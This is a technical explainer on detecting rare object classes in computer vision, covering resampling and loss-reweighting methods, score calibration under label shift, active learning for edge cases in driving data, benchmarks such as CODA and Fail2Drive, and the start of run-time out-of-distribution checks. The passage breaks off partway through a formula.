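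In *Equalization Loss v2*, Tan, Lu and colleagues (2020) added up these upward and downward forces over a whole training run. The totals were about equal for frequent classes, but the ratio of upward to downward was close to zero for rare classes. Their ordinary detector scored 0.0 on LVIS's rare classes.

Default settings also hurt rare classes by discarding low-scoring boxes. When Gupta and colleagues ran a detector with COCO's defaults, which drop boxes scoring below 0.05 and keep at most 100 per image, its AP on rare classes was 0.8. Keeping boxes with any score, up to 300 per image, raised this to 3.4 without retraining. A detector in a car or on a drone can't return 300 boxes per image, so it may detect rare classes even less well in the field than its AP suggests.

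### Repeating images of rare classes

The standard remedy is repeat factor sampling, which Gupta and colleagues adapted from earlier work on predicting hashtags:

1. For each class c, calculate f(c), the share of training images that contain it.
2. Give the class a repeat factor of r(c) = max(1, √(t / f(c))), where t is a threshold, usually 0.001.
3. Give each image the largest repeat factor among its classes.
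4. In each pass through the training data, repeat the image that many times on average.

A class that appears in 10 of 100,000 images has f = 0.0001, so its repeat factor is √(0.001 / 0.0001) = √10, or about 3.2. A class with a single image gets a factor of 10. Classes in more than 0.1% of images get a factor of 1, so they cause no repetition. The square root means the method reduces the imbalance without removing it. Among classes below the threshold, one 100 times rarer than another still appears one-tenth as often in training.

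On the first release of LVIS, this raised the rare-class score from 3.2 to 13.4 and lowered the frequent-class score only from 27.7 to 27.1. (These are mask AP scores, which on LVIS are close to box AP.) Stronger balancing raised the rare-class score less, to 9.8 with t = 0.01 and to 8.5 with class-aware sampling, which picks a class at random and then an image containing it. Class-aware sampling also cut the frequent-class score to 22.3. A likely reason is that the detector trained on the same few photographs so often that it memorised them.

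### Repeating objects instead of images

Repeating an image for its rare objects also repeats everything else in it. If a photograph shows one birdfeeder and twelve chairs, a repeat factor of 3.2 adds about two birdfeeders and 26 chairs per pass. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2021) found in *Image-Level or Object-Level?* that repeat factor sampling increased the number of frequent-class objects by 18%.

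Their method, RIO, combines image repetition with a memory bank of individual objects. Whenever a rare object appears in training, the software stores its box and its features, the numbers the detector computes for it just before classification. It keeps up to 60 entries per class and replaces the oldest first. When the class next appears, the software adds 20 stored entries to the training batch. This gives the detector more training in classifying birdfeeders without adding any chairs, and the backbone doesn't have to process another image.

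On LVIS v1 with a ResNet-50 backbone, the rare-class score was 2.6 without resampling, 10.7 with repeat factor sampling and 14.6 with RIO. The frequent-class score fell only slightly, from 31.0 to 30.6 and 30.4 respectively. RIO needs to repeat photographs as well as reuse entries from its bank. If a class has only one photograph and it isn't repeated, the bank gains new entries from it only once per pass, and most of those entries soon come from an outdated version of the detector.

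### Changing the loss

Developers can also leave the sampling alone and change how strongly each example affects training. The best-known method of this type, focal loss, was designed for a different imbalance. One-stage detectors score 10,000 to 100,000 candidate positions per image, nearly all of them background. Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the detector already gets right:

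FL = −α × (1 − p)^γ × log(p)

Here p is the probability the detector gives the correct answer, and α balances objects against background. Setting γ = 2 multiplies the loss by 0.0001 for an easy background patch with p = 0.99, but by 0.25 for an uncertain one with p = 0.5. But γ is the same for every class, so focal loss doesn't compensate when one class has a thousand times fewer examples than another.

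The original equalization loss stops candidate boxes that contain an object of another class from lowering the predicted scores of rare classes during training, but background boxes still lower them. On LVIS v1 without resampling, this raised the detector's benchmark score on rare classes only from 0.0 to 2.1.

Equalization loss v2 measures the imbalance during training and corrects it for each class separately. Let g be the sum of all upward pushes on a class so far, divided by the sum of all downward ones. Tan and colleagues multiply the next pushes by

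- downward: r = 1 / (1 + exp(−12 × (g − 0.8)))
- upward: q = 1 + 4 × (1 − r)

For a well-balanced class with g = 1, r is 0.92 and q is 1.3, so little changes. For a rare class with g = 0.1, r is about 0.0002 and q is about 5, so downward pushes nearly vanish until the upward ones catch up. The loss reached a rare-class score of 14.9 without resampling, compared with 11.5 for repeat factor sampling with an ordinary loss. Unlike repeating images, it also doesn't lengthen each pass through the data.

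Seesaw loss works with classifiers that use softmax, which makes classes compete for a total probability of 1. It belongs to a family of losses that build the number of training objects into the softmax, according to Tan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Equalization Losses*. For an object of class i, with raw scores z and object counts n, losses of this kind compute

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(zᵢ) + Σₖ (nₖ / nᵢ)^π × exp(zₖ)]

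where the sum runs over all other classes and π sets the strength. Suppose the object is one of 10,000 chairs and class k has 10 birdfeeders. With π = 1, the birdfeeder term shrinks to a thousandth, so the chair hardly pushes the birdfeeder score down. Seesaw loss applies the factor only when class k is rarer than class i. It also has a second factor that restores some of the push when the detector mistakes the chair for a birdfeeder, since otherwise false alarms would increase.

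Balanced group softmax prevents most of the competition instead of weighting it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Classifier Imbalance for Long-tail Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax*, noticed that the classifier's weights for a class grew with its number of training objects and were close to zero for the rarest classes. They therefore sort the classes into four groups, with fewer than 10, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and at least 1,000 objects, and compute a separate softmax in each:

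pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ), summed only over the classes k in the same group as j

If a box has a raw score of 2 for a rare class and 4 for a frequent one, an ordinary softmax over the two gives the rare class a probability of only 0.12, even when it is the correct class. Putting the rare class in a separate group stops it from competing directly with the frequent one. But each group would then assign every box to one of its classes, so each group also has an "others" class for objects that belong elsewhere. If "others" has a raw score of 0, the rare class gets a probability of 0.88. Training uses only eight "others" examples for each object that belongs to the group, so that "others" doesn't become the new dominant class.

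*Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2022) adapts focal loss to uneven classes. It uses the same ratio g as equalization loss v2 to give each class its own exponent, γ = 2 + 8 × (1 − g), and multiplies the loss by γ / 2. A class with g = 1 keeps ordinary focal loss. With g = 0.1, γ is 9.2 and the multiplier is 4.6. If the detector nearly misses an object of that class (p = 0.1), the loss is multiplied by 4.6 × 0.9^9.2 = 1.7, compared with 0.81 under focal loss. For an easy background patch (p = 0.9), the factor falls from 0.01 to practically zero.

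### How the losses compare

Li and colleagues reran the earlier methods on LVIS v1 under the same conditions. All the detectors in the table have a ResNet-50 backbone and already use repeat factor sampling, so the gains are in addition to any from that sampling.

| Detector and method | Rare | Common | Frequent | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary loss | 14.7 | 22.2 | 30.5 | 24.1 |
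| Faster R-CNN, equalization loss | 15.7 | 24.4 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, equalization loss v2 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 31.2 | 25.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, balanced group softmax | 17.2 | 24.9 | 31.1 | 26.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, seesaw loss | 17.5 | 25.3 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| One-stage detector, focal loss | 14.3 | 23.8 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| One-stage detector, equalized focal loss | 20.2 | 26.1 | 32.4 | 27.5 |

Equalized focal loss has the highest rare-class score, but it runs on a different detector, so it should be compared with that detector's own baseline of 14.3. It gains 5.9 points, about a third of the 18.4-point difference between rare and frequent classes. Seesaw loss gains 2.8 points on Faster R-CNN. The difference between seesaw loss and balanced group softmax is too small to be meaningful, since the rare-class score varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between identical training runs in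 Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the first release.

Equalization loss v2 gains only 1.7 points here, although it gained almost 15 without resampling. Both methods correct the same gradient imbalance, so a developer who already repeats images should expect much less from a new loss than its original paper reports. Comparing scores between papers is also risky. RIO's 14.6 is well above Chang and colleagues' baseline of 10.7, but it only equals the score of the plain Faster R-CNN in this table, which trained for longer and could return more boxes per image.

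The choice of loss seems to matter most for some fast detectors. YOLOX-M, a medium-sized YOLO model, scored 5.3 on rare classes even with repeat factor sampling. Changing how it assigns training boxes and using focal loss raised this to 7.1. Replacing focal loss with equalized focal loss then raised it to 23.8, while the frequent-class score stayed about the same. On COCO, where classes are much more balanced, equalized focal loss made almost no difference.

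### A larger backbone and more data

The detector RichSem nearly eliminated the difference between rare and other classes on LVIS, scoring 50.2 on rare classes and 52.0 overall. Meng, Dai and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Rich Semantics and Coarse Locations for Long-tailed Object Detection* (2023). They started from DINO, a transformer-based detector, and added photographs from ImageNet-21k, a collection with labels for whole images but no boxes. About 1.5 million of the collection's photographs show LVIS classes.

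A whole-image label can mislead a detector because a photograph labelled "ball" may also show a dog, and a random crop may contain only the dog. To address this, Meng and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare each cropped image with the names of all LVIS classes. This gives each crop a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes, for example mostly "dog" and a little "ball". An extra branch of the detector learns to reproduce these soft labels, treating the whole image as one rough box. The branch is not needed after training, so it does not slow the finished detector.

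The published runs make it possible to separate most of the contributions. Swin-L is a transformer backbone much larger than ResNet-50.

| Backbone | Training length | Extra photographs | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | no | 24.1 | 32.2 |
| Swin-L | standard | no | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| Swin-L | double | no | 42.8 | 49.7 |
| Swin-L | double | yes | 50.2 | 52.0 |

The rare-class score rose 26.1 points between the first and last rows. The backbone contributed 17.1 of these points, the extra photographs with their soft labels 7.4, and longer training 1.6. But the backbone raised the scores of all classes by similar amounts, so rare classes remained well behind frequent ones. The extra photographs nearly closed that gap because they left the frequent-class score unchanged. They helped rare classes largely by supplying more examples of them, since the 1.5 million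 photographs cover 997 LVIS classes, an average of about 1,500 each.

The detector could already locate rare objects fairly well but could not classify them, so it gained little from more boxes. In tests with ResNet-50, adding boxes from another detection dataset without their class labels gained 0.7 points on rare classes, compared with 6.3 for the ImageNet photographs with soft labels.

The table has no row for balancing because all of Meng and colleagues' runs used repeat factor sampling. Other experiments suggest that the large backbone depended on it, since a larger backbone seems to help rare classes little unless they have enough influence on training. Without resampling, Chang and colleagues' rare-class score rose only from 2.6 to 4.3 when they replaced ResNet-50 with the larger ResNeXt-101. With repeat factor sampling, it rose from 10.7 to 14.8. In Li and colleagues' experiments,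 moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 added 0.1 points with focal loss and 3.3 with equalized focal loss.

Open-vocabulary detectors rely even more on outside data. They use what they learned from large collections of captioned images to compare each image region with written class names, so they can look for a class that has no labelled boxes. Rarity in LVIS means less for these detectors, because a class with three LVIS photographs may appear in thousands of captioned ones. In that case, a high rare-class score shows broad pretraining rather than learning from three examples.

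Fine-tuning can undo some of the breadth a model gains from pretraining. When Meng and colleagues used CLIP's image network as the backbone and fine-tuned it on LVIS, the rare-class score fell from 24.1 to 22.2. They attribute the drop to the network adapting to LVIS's skewed class frequencies. Developers who fine-tune a broadly pretrained model on their own skewed data may still need to rebalance that data.

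### Correcting scores for field frequencies

Rebalancing makes a detector behave as if rare classes were more frequent than they are. This improves the rare-class score on LVIS but can cause many false alarms in the field. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule: the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the class's frequency times the probability of such an image given the class. Tan and colleagues also use this rule to explain why detectors favour frequent classes.

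Suppose a detector returns a calibrated score s, meaning that at the training frequencies a share s of the boxes with that score are correct. Let a be the share of candidate boxes that contain the object in training, and b the share in the field. In training, the odds that the box is correct are

s / (1 − s) = [p(image | object) / p(image | no object)] × [a / (1 − a)]

In the field, the last factor becomes b / (1 − b). If nothing else changes, then

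field odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

If half of the training candidates contain the object, a = 0.5 and a / (1 − a) = 1. If 1 in 100 candidates contains it in the field, b = 0.01 and b / (1 − b) = 1/99. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, so the field odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11. The corrected probability is therefore 1/12, or about 0.08, and eleven of every twelve boxes with that score would be false alarms. A box would need a score of about 0.999 to have a 90% probability of being correct in the field.

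Repeat factor sampling has a milder effect because it leaves the classes far from equal odds. For a class with a repeat factor of 3.2, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 0.74 at the original frequencies. A weighted loss shifts the odds in the same way. Multiplying the gradients that raise a score by 5 and those that lower it by 0.5 inflates the odds tenfold. In equalization loss v2 these weights change throughout training, so no single known factor can reverse the shift, and the developer would need to recalibrate the scores on labelled images with realistic class frequencies.

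The correction assumes pure label shift, meaning that p(image | object) and p(image | no object) are the same in training and in the field. For a wildlife camera, this assumption fails if the foxes now appear at night, or if the new site has fox-coloured rocks that the training images lacked. The developer also has to know b, and Lipton and colleagues' method for estimating it relies on the same assumption.

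This problem does not show up in AP, because the correction keeps each class's boxes in the same order. LVIS also checks each class on only a small share of the images without it, so most possible false alarms go uncounted. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with an ordinary detector on COCO, and its AP fell by about two points when they checked each class on 5,000 images without it instead of 50.

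False alarms may be acceptable. If missing a pedestrian in a wheelchair is far worse than braking for nothing, the developer can act on a corrected probability of 0.08. The correction is still useful because it lets the developer choose the threshold based on how bad each error is, rather than having the sampling method determine it.

### Too little variety in ten images

Balancing can't add variety that the training images lack. If all ten photographs of a birdfeeder show it hanging from a branch in summer, repeating them or raising their weight doesn't teach the detector what a birdfeeder looks like on a pole in the snow. Chang and colleagues' memory bank adds only slight variation, since its entries come from the same photographs under different random augmentations and from earlier versions of the detector. Copy-paste puts the object in new surroundings, which may explain why it improved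 rare-class scores even when combined with repeat factor sampling, but the pasted object still comes from one of the ten photographs.

Equalized focal loss seems to correct an imbalance between classes more easily than it makes up for a lack of examples. On Open Images, a larger dataset with 500 classes in its detection benchmark, AP50 for the rarest fifth of the classes rose from 19.4 to 52.8 with this loss and no resampling, slightly above the 50.9 for the most frequent fifth. On LVIS, the same loss left rare classes 12 points behind frequent ones. A rare LVIS class has at most ten images, whereas every class in an earlier release of the Open Images benchmark had more than 100 training examples, according to Gupta and colleagues. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

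These gains don't measure field performance, because LVIS draws its training and test images from the same collection of photographs. Rare-class scores are unstable even within that collection. One of Gupta and colleagues' detectors scored 14.5 on the 5,000 validation images of the first release and 8.8 on its 20,000 test images. On random sets of 5,000 test images it averaged 11.5, so about half of the drop came from the size of the test set, as AP tends to be too high when a class has very few test examples. To test whether a rebalanced detector finds wheelchairs in a new city, a developer needs a fair number of photographs of wheelchairs from that city, and ordinary recordings will contain few.

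## Finding and collecting edge cases

Developers can record far more images than they can label. In experiments for *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks* (2019), people needed at least 35 seconds on average to draw boxes around the pedestrians in a typical urban road image. At that rate, labelling 2 million images would take about 19,400 hours, while labelling a selection of 19,000 would take about 185 hours. Most recordings show ordinary scenes that the detector already handles well, so developers use software to pick out the few images worth labelling.

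### The collection loop

The search works best as a loop, because each new version of a detector fails on different images:

1. Log images while the detector is in use.
2. Score the unlabelled images by how much the detector is likely to learn from them, and pick the best.
3. Have people label these images, and set some of them aside as a test.
4. Retrain the detector on the old and new images together.
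5. Test the new version on the images set aside and on the ordinary test set.
6. Release it if it handles the failure better and nothing else worse, then start again.

Researchers call steps 2 to 4 active learning, because the detector's own output helps to decide which images it trains on next.

The test in step 5 has to contain new examples of the same failure, because an ordinary test set has too few of them to show whether the repair worked. The examples should also come from different recordings than the training images. If a car's camera records a fallen tree for three seconds at ten frames a second, the 30 frames are nearly identical. A detector trained on 27 of them will probably pass a test on the other three, even if it would miss the next fallen tree.

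### Signals for choosing images

The simplest signal is the detector's uncertainty. If it gives a probability p that there is a pedestrian at some position, the entropy of that answer is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Binary entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99, so images with many predictions near p = 0.5 score highest.

But a detector can be confident and wrong, especially about things it has never trained on. Developers can check for this with an ensemble, which is a group of detectors with the same design but different random starting weights. The detectors tend to agree where the training images settled the answer and to differ elsewhere. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, measured the disagreement by mutual information:

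MI = H(average probability) − average of the detectors' own H(p)

Suppose one detector gives a shape a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1, and each detector's entropy is 0.47, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both detectors give 0.5, each has the maximum entropy of 1, but the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 because their predictions are the same.

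Haussmann's team at NVIDIA trained six detectors on 100,000 random road images and used them to choose 200,000 more. The team scored the retrained detectors by wMAP, a version of mAP that averages over object sizes. Choosing images at random gave a wMAP of 73.4, and choosing them by mutual information gave 75.3. Adding up the entropies of all predicted boxes gave 75.7, but this method favoured crowded images, which had 7.1 million boxes to label instead of 4.8 million. Choosing the images on which the detectors disagreed least gave only 68.0.

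Picking the highest-scoring images also tends to select consecutive video frames, from which the detector learns much the same thing. One remedy is to multiply each image's uncertainty by the distance between its features and those of the nearest image already chosen. An image with an uncertainty of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 then scores 0.09, and ranks below one with an uncertainty of 0.6 and a distance of 0.8, which scores 0.48. Haussmann and colleagues compared selection methods in a smaller test by adding 10,000 images. The best version of this method reached 71.3, compared with 70.4 for uncertainty alone and 69.7 for random choice.

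When developers know of a failure, they can search for more examples of it. A vision-language model converts images and written phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar content. A search for "person carrying a ladder" returns the images with the closest embeddings, and a search with the failed image returns similar scenes. These searches also find scenes where the detector is confidently wrong, but someone first has to describe the failure or supply an example.

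### Software and experts choosing night images

Haussmann and colleagues also tried active learning on a known weakness. Their detector had trained on 850,000 images, few of which showed people or bicycles at night. An ensemble of eight detectors scored 2 million unlabelled night images, and software took the top 19,000, alternating between the two classes. Human experts separately picked 19,000 night images they expected to help most. The team labelled both selections, kept a tenth of each for testing, and trained two detectors, each on the original images plus the rest of one selection. They repeated this with three different splits.

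The table gives the gains in wMAP over the original detector, in per cent.

| Test images | Images added to training | Bicycle | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selections | experts' choice | +1.36 | +0.74 | +0.62 |
| Both selections | software's choice | +5.94 | +3.28 | +1.07 |
| Experts' selection only | experts' choice | +2.28 | +1.28 | +0.58 |
| Experts' selection only | software's choice | +3.18 | +1.35 | +0.28 |

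The test on both selections favours the software, because about half of the test images come from the software's selection. On the experts' images alone, the software's selection still improved bicycle detection more than the experts' selection did, and improved person detection about as much. That test may even favour the experts, because they often picked long runs of frames from one video, and a random split can put neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets.

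Labelling costs were within 5% of each other, so the software did at least as well as the experts without anyone having to look through the recordings. But the experiment had no comparison group of randomly chosen night images, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from good selection and how much from adding some 17,000 labelled night scenes. Without absolute scores, the share of the gap closed is also unknown.

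The new detectors scored about the same as the old one on the original test set, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the night images had not helped.

Selection can also rebalance the training data. In another experiment, the NVIDIA team ran three rounds of selection on the 850,000 labelled images and let the software pick the same difficult images in more than one round. The resulting detector, trained on 402,000 different images, scored 73.2, while one trained on all 850,000 scored 69.0. The score for bicycles rose from 55.6 to 65.3, and the score for cars fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.9. When the software could pick only new images, the detector's score fell from 70.9 after the first round to 69.5 after the third, probably because mostly easy images were left.

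### Rare objects and hard objects

A detector may be uncertain about an object because it has seen too few training examples or because the image contains too little information. If the object is rare, such as a lorry with a crane folded over its cab, a few labelled examples may be enough to teach the detector about it. But no number of labels will add the missing detail to a pedestrian four pixels wide. Uncertainty is high in both cases, so a method that selects examples by uncertainty uses part of the labelling budget on objects that can't teach the detector much.

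In theory, mutual information should remove this problem, since it subtracts the uncertainty that all the detectors share. In practice, detectors also disagree about hard objects, perhaps because small differences in training lead to different predictions when the image contains little information about the object.

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, looked for rarity directly. The team, at Waymo, worked with a detector that finds vehicles in 3D from lidar data. Their method has five steps:

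1. Train the detector on the recordings that already have labels.
2. Run it on all recordings, and take its features for every object it finds.
3. Compress the features and fit a model of how common each combination of values is.
4. Give each object x a rareness score of −log p(x), where p(x) is the density of objects with similar features.
5. Have people label the rarest objects, and let software label the rest.

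The density model is a normalising flow, a reversible function f that bends and stretches the features until they follow a bell curve. The density then follows from

log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det(df/dx)|

where the last term corrects for the stretching. With a single feature that f doubles, an ordinary car at the centre of the bell curve has a density of 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 and a rareness of 0.2 (using natural logarithms). A flatbed trailer three standard deviations from the centre has a density of 0.0044 × 2 = 0.0089 and a rareness of 4.7.

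The objects that scored as rarest included trailers, a loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, along with some wrongly drawn labels. But the method scores only objects that the detector has found, so any object the detector misses completely never reaches the annotators.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues hid the labels of 90% of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset. They then used each selection method to choose 1,268 objects to label, about 3% of those with hidden labels. Vehicles longer than seven metres served as a known rare group.

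| How the objects were chosen | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without hard objects | 31.9% |

The filter for hard objects dropped any that had 200 or fewer lidar points or were more than 50 metres away. This nearly doubled the share of large vehicles found through disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also used the hidden labels to pick the objects on which the detector did worst, which no developer could do in practice. Even with this perfect knowledge of the errors, the detector did not improve, because the objects picked were mostly hard ones.

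When the team combined low density with the filter and labelled 3% of the hidden objects, AP on large vehicles rose from 43.6 to about 57.1. This closed about 81% of the gap between partial labelling and full labelling, which scored 60.2. Labelling 6% closed all of it. That gap is different from the one between test and field performance. Even with every label, the detector scored 30 points lower on large vehicles than on ordinary ones. To reduce that difference by searching, developers would need recordings with more large vehicles.

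These results are compatible with NVIDIA's. Selection by disagreement still found five times as many large vehicles as random choice, but it used much of the budget on objects too faint or distant to be worth labelling.

### Meteor and Genario

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a commercial version of the loop that also automates the search for a cause. Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and more than 8 million vehicles upload data to it every day. The company calls its search tool Meteor and its scene generator Genario.

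*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains why the company doesn't rely on collecting more data at random. A large neural network's error is typically proportional to the number of training examples raised to a small negative power, often −0.1 or closer to zero. At −0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many examples. Training also minimises the average loss, which hardly depends on rare scenes. If one image in 100,000 shows a fallen motorcyclist and has a loss of 5, it adds 0.00005 to an average that might be 0.1.

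They propose minimising the loss on the worst kind of scene instead:

minimise over θ [ maximum over s of the average loss on G(s) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s is a kind of scene, such as "motorcyclist riding towards traffic", and G(s) is a collection of varied examples of it. Averaging over many examples of the same kind reduces the effect of accidents such as wrong labels. Taking the single worst image would be simpler, but that image might only look worst because its label is wrong.

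Meteor searches for s. A vision-language model has already written a description of about 120 words for every clip in Mobileye's archive and scored the clip for properties such as rarity and visibility. When the driving model fails, Meteor proceeds as follows:

1. It proposes a cause. In one published example, the model seemed to rely on seeing a pedestrian's head, torso and legs together.
2. It writes search queries that fit the cause, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
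3. It retrieves matching scenes and runs the model on them.
4. If the model does significantly worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds scenes of this kind to the training set.

When the archive has too few examples, Genario generates variants with other objects, light or weather.

The third step improves on collecting failures one by one because it checks whether a failure recurs before anyone spends effort on it. However, neither of Mobileye's accounts reports a measured effect, such as a detection score before and after retraining or a comparison with simpler selection. The examples show that Meteor can produce plausible explanations, but they don't establish whether retraining on the scenes it finds works better than retraining on scenes chosen by disagreement or low density.

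### Tests built from edge cases

Collected edge cases can also serve as a public test. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 real road scenes with 5,937 unusual objects, such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. Each object blocked the car's path or was about to, and more than 90% belonged to classes outside the team's list of common ones.

Most of the scenes in CODA came from a search of a million unlabelled scenes for objects that lidar had registered but a camera-based detector had not recognised. Software grouped the lidar points into objects, projected these onto the image, and removed buildings, plants and anything the detector identified as a common road user. This left about a tenth of the scenes for people to check, and 1,057 were included in the dataset.

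The best detector, a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, had an average recall of 12.8%, which is the share of objects it found, averaged over the ten COCO thresholds for box accuracy. A well-placed box counted even if its class was wrong. On BDD100K itself, the detector's average recall was 40.4%.

The low figure mostly reflects objects missing from training. On unusual examples of common classes, such as oddly shaped lorries, the same detector reached 27.5%. The strict thresholds also lowered the scores. At an IoU of 0.5, the detector found 58% of these objects. The test was also harder because, when choosing scenes, Li and colleagues removed most objects that a detector could already recognise. All these results date from 2022, and nearly all the detectors had a fixed list of classes, a limit that open-vocabulary detectors don't have.

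Detecting an obstacle is only useful if the car reacts to it. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested whole driving systems on 100 pairs of short routes in the simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On the routes with something new, the success rate of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points.

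*Fail2Drive* tests driving, not detection alone. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop in success rate, from 85% to 58%, even though it doesn't need to detect anything because the simulator gives it the true position of every object. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still drove into it at full speed. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them could be completed.

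Some of the failures came from detection. Two models were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. TransFuser++ sometimes predicted no box for other unfamiliar obstacles, even though they were clearly visible in the lidar data. Stickers and snow on stop signs had no effect on three of the four strongest models. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that results in CARLA may not transfer to real roads.

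### How many kinds of surprise remain

A developer can estimate how much a search has missed from the search's own results. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 surprises, and 600 of them are of a type that appears only once in the log. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

share of further surprises that will be of a new type ≈ types seen once / all surprises logged = 600 / 10,000 = 6%

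Of the 10,000 surprises in the log, 600 are the only one of their type. Each of these would have been new to a log of the other 9,999, so about 6% of surprises are new to a log of this size. If the fleet logs 1,000 more, about 60 will be of types not yet in the log.

The estimate assumes that future surprises come from the same conditions as past ones, so it is of little use for a new city or the first winter. It also includes only failures that a person or a system detected. Finally, it depends on how finely developers divide the types. If they count an overturned red lorry and an overturned white one as different types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

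Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, used a similar calculation in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) to question whether companies can make cars safe by fixing one failure after another. He compared two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The table adds the Good–Turing estimate to his figures.

| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
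|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each type occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types seen in the test | practically all | about 1% |
| Further surprises of a new type | about 0% | about 99% |
| Miles per surprise after repairing all types seen | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

When there are many types of edge case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make the car barely safer. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but together they make up much of the risk.

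The calculation treats every type as a separate problem, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that many failures share a cause that developers can identify and fix. For example, a detector that relies on visible legs may miss a pedestrian behind a car bonnet, one in a long coat and one at the edge of the picture. Suppose the 100,000 types in Koopman's example belong to 100 such groups of 1,000. Each group would turn up about ten times in a billion miles, and if fixing the shared cause fixed every type in the group, the car with many types would be no harder to repair than the car with few. Koopman accepted part of this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he wrote that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations would help.

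The disagreement therefore depends on how far a repair carries over to related cases, and there is little direct evidence on this. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only large vehicles, the detector got better at large vehicles but not at ordinary ones. In the *ContextShift* experiments on altered COCO images, training on one kind of change helped mainly with that kind. The groups that people name may also differ from the groups of objects that a detector handles alike. Deer and pigs are both animals, but the models in *Fail2Drive* responded to them differently. A developer could check whether a repair carries over by retraining on deer and zebras and then testing on pigs.

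In his more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that an edge case need not contain anything unusual. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it. Both scenes consist of a person, a pole and a sign, all common in training data, and the number of such combinations is practically unlimited.

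Retraining can also fail to fix a known edge case. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses in Austin after a software update, according to the school district's statements in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Koopman thinks developers need to find only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. For the rest, he expects cars to depend on remote human assistants, who can help only if the car detects that it needs them.

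## Handling unfamiliar inputs at run time

Developers add checks that run alongside the detector and flag inputs that look unlike the training data, so that a car or other system can detect when it needs help.

### Mislabelled objects and ignored objects

A detector can give an unknown object a wrong label, often with high confidence, or return no box for it. Ordinary training makes a missing box more likely because it teaches the detector to ignore everything outside its classes.

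Most run-time checks score each detected box by how well it fits the known classes. Such a check can keep a moose from being accepted as a lorry, but only if the detector returned a box for the moose. Lowering the confidence threshold gives the check more boxes to score, but the detector can still miss objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that an unfamiliar background can suppress an object's box at every confidence level.

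Open-set detection addresses both failures by adding an "unknown" class to the detector and training it to put boxes around unfamiliar objects too. Training examples for this class are hard to find because it is meant to include every kind of object that nobody anticipated.

### Virtual outlier synthesis

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, make artificial examples of the unknown. These consist of object features rather than pixels:

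1. During training, store the features of 1,000 recent objects from each class.
2. Calculate the mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, which describes how the features vary together. This treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, or Gaussian.
3. Draw 10,000 random points from each cloud and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
4. Train the detector as usual, with an extra loss that separates real objects from virtual outliers.

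If a single feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the least likely of 10,000 points is typically about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, near 1.1 or 8.9. That point is just beyond the known examples, so it is more useful for drawing a tight boundary than a point far away.

The extra loss uses the energy score:

E = −log Σₖ wₖ × exp(fₖ)

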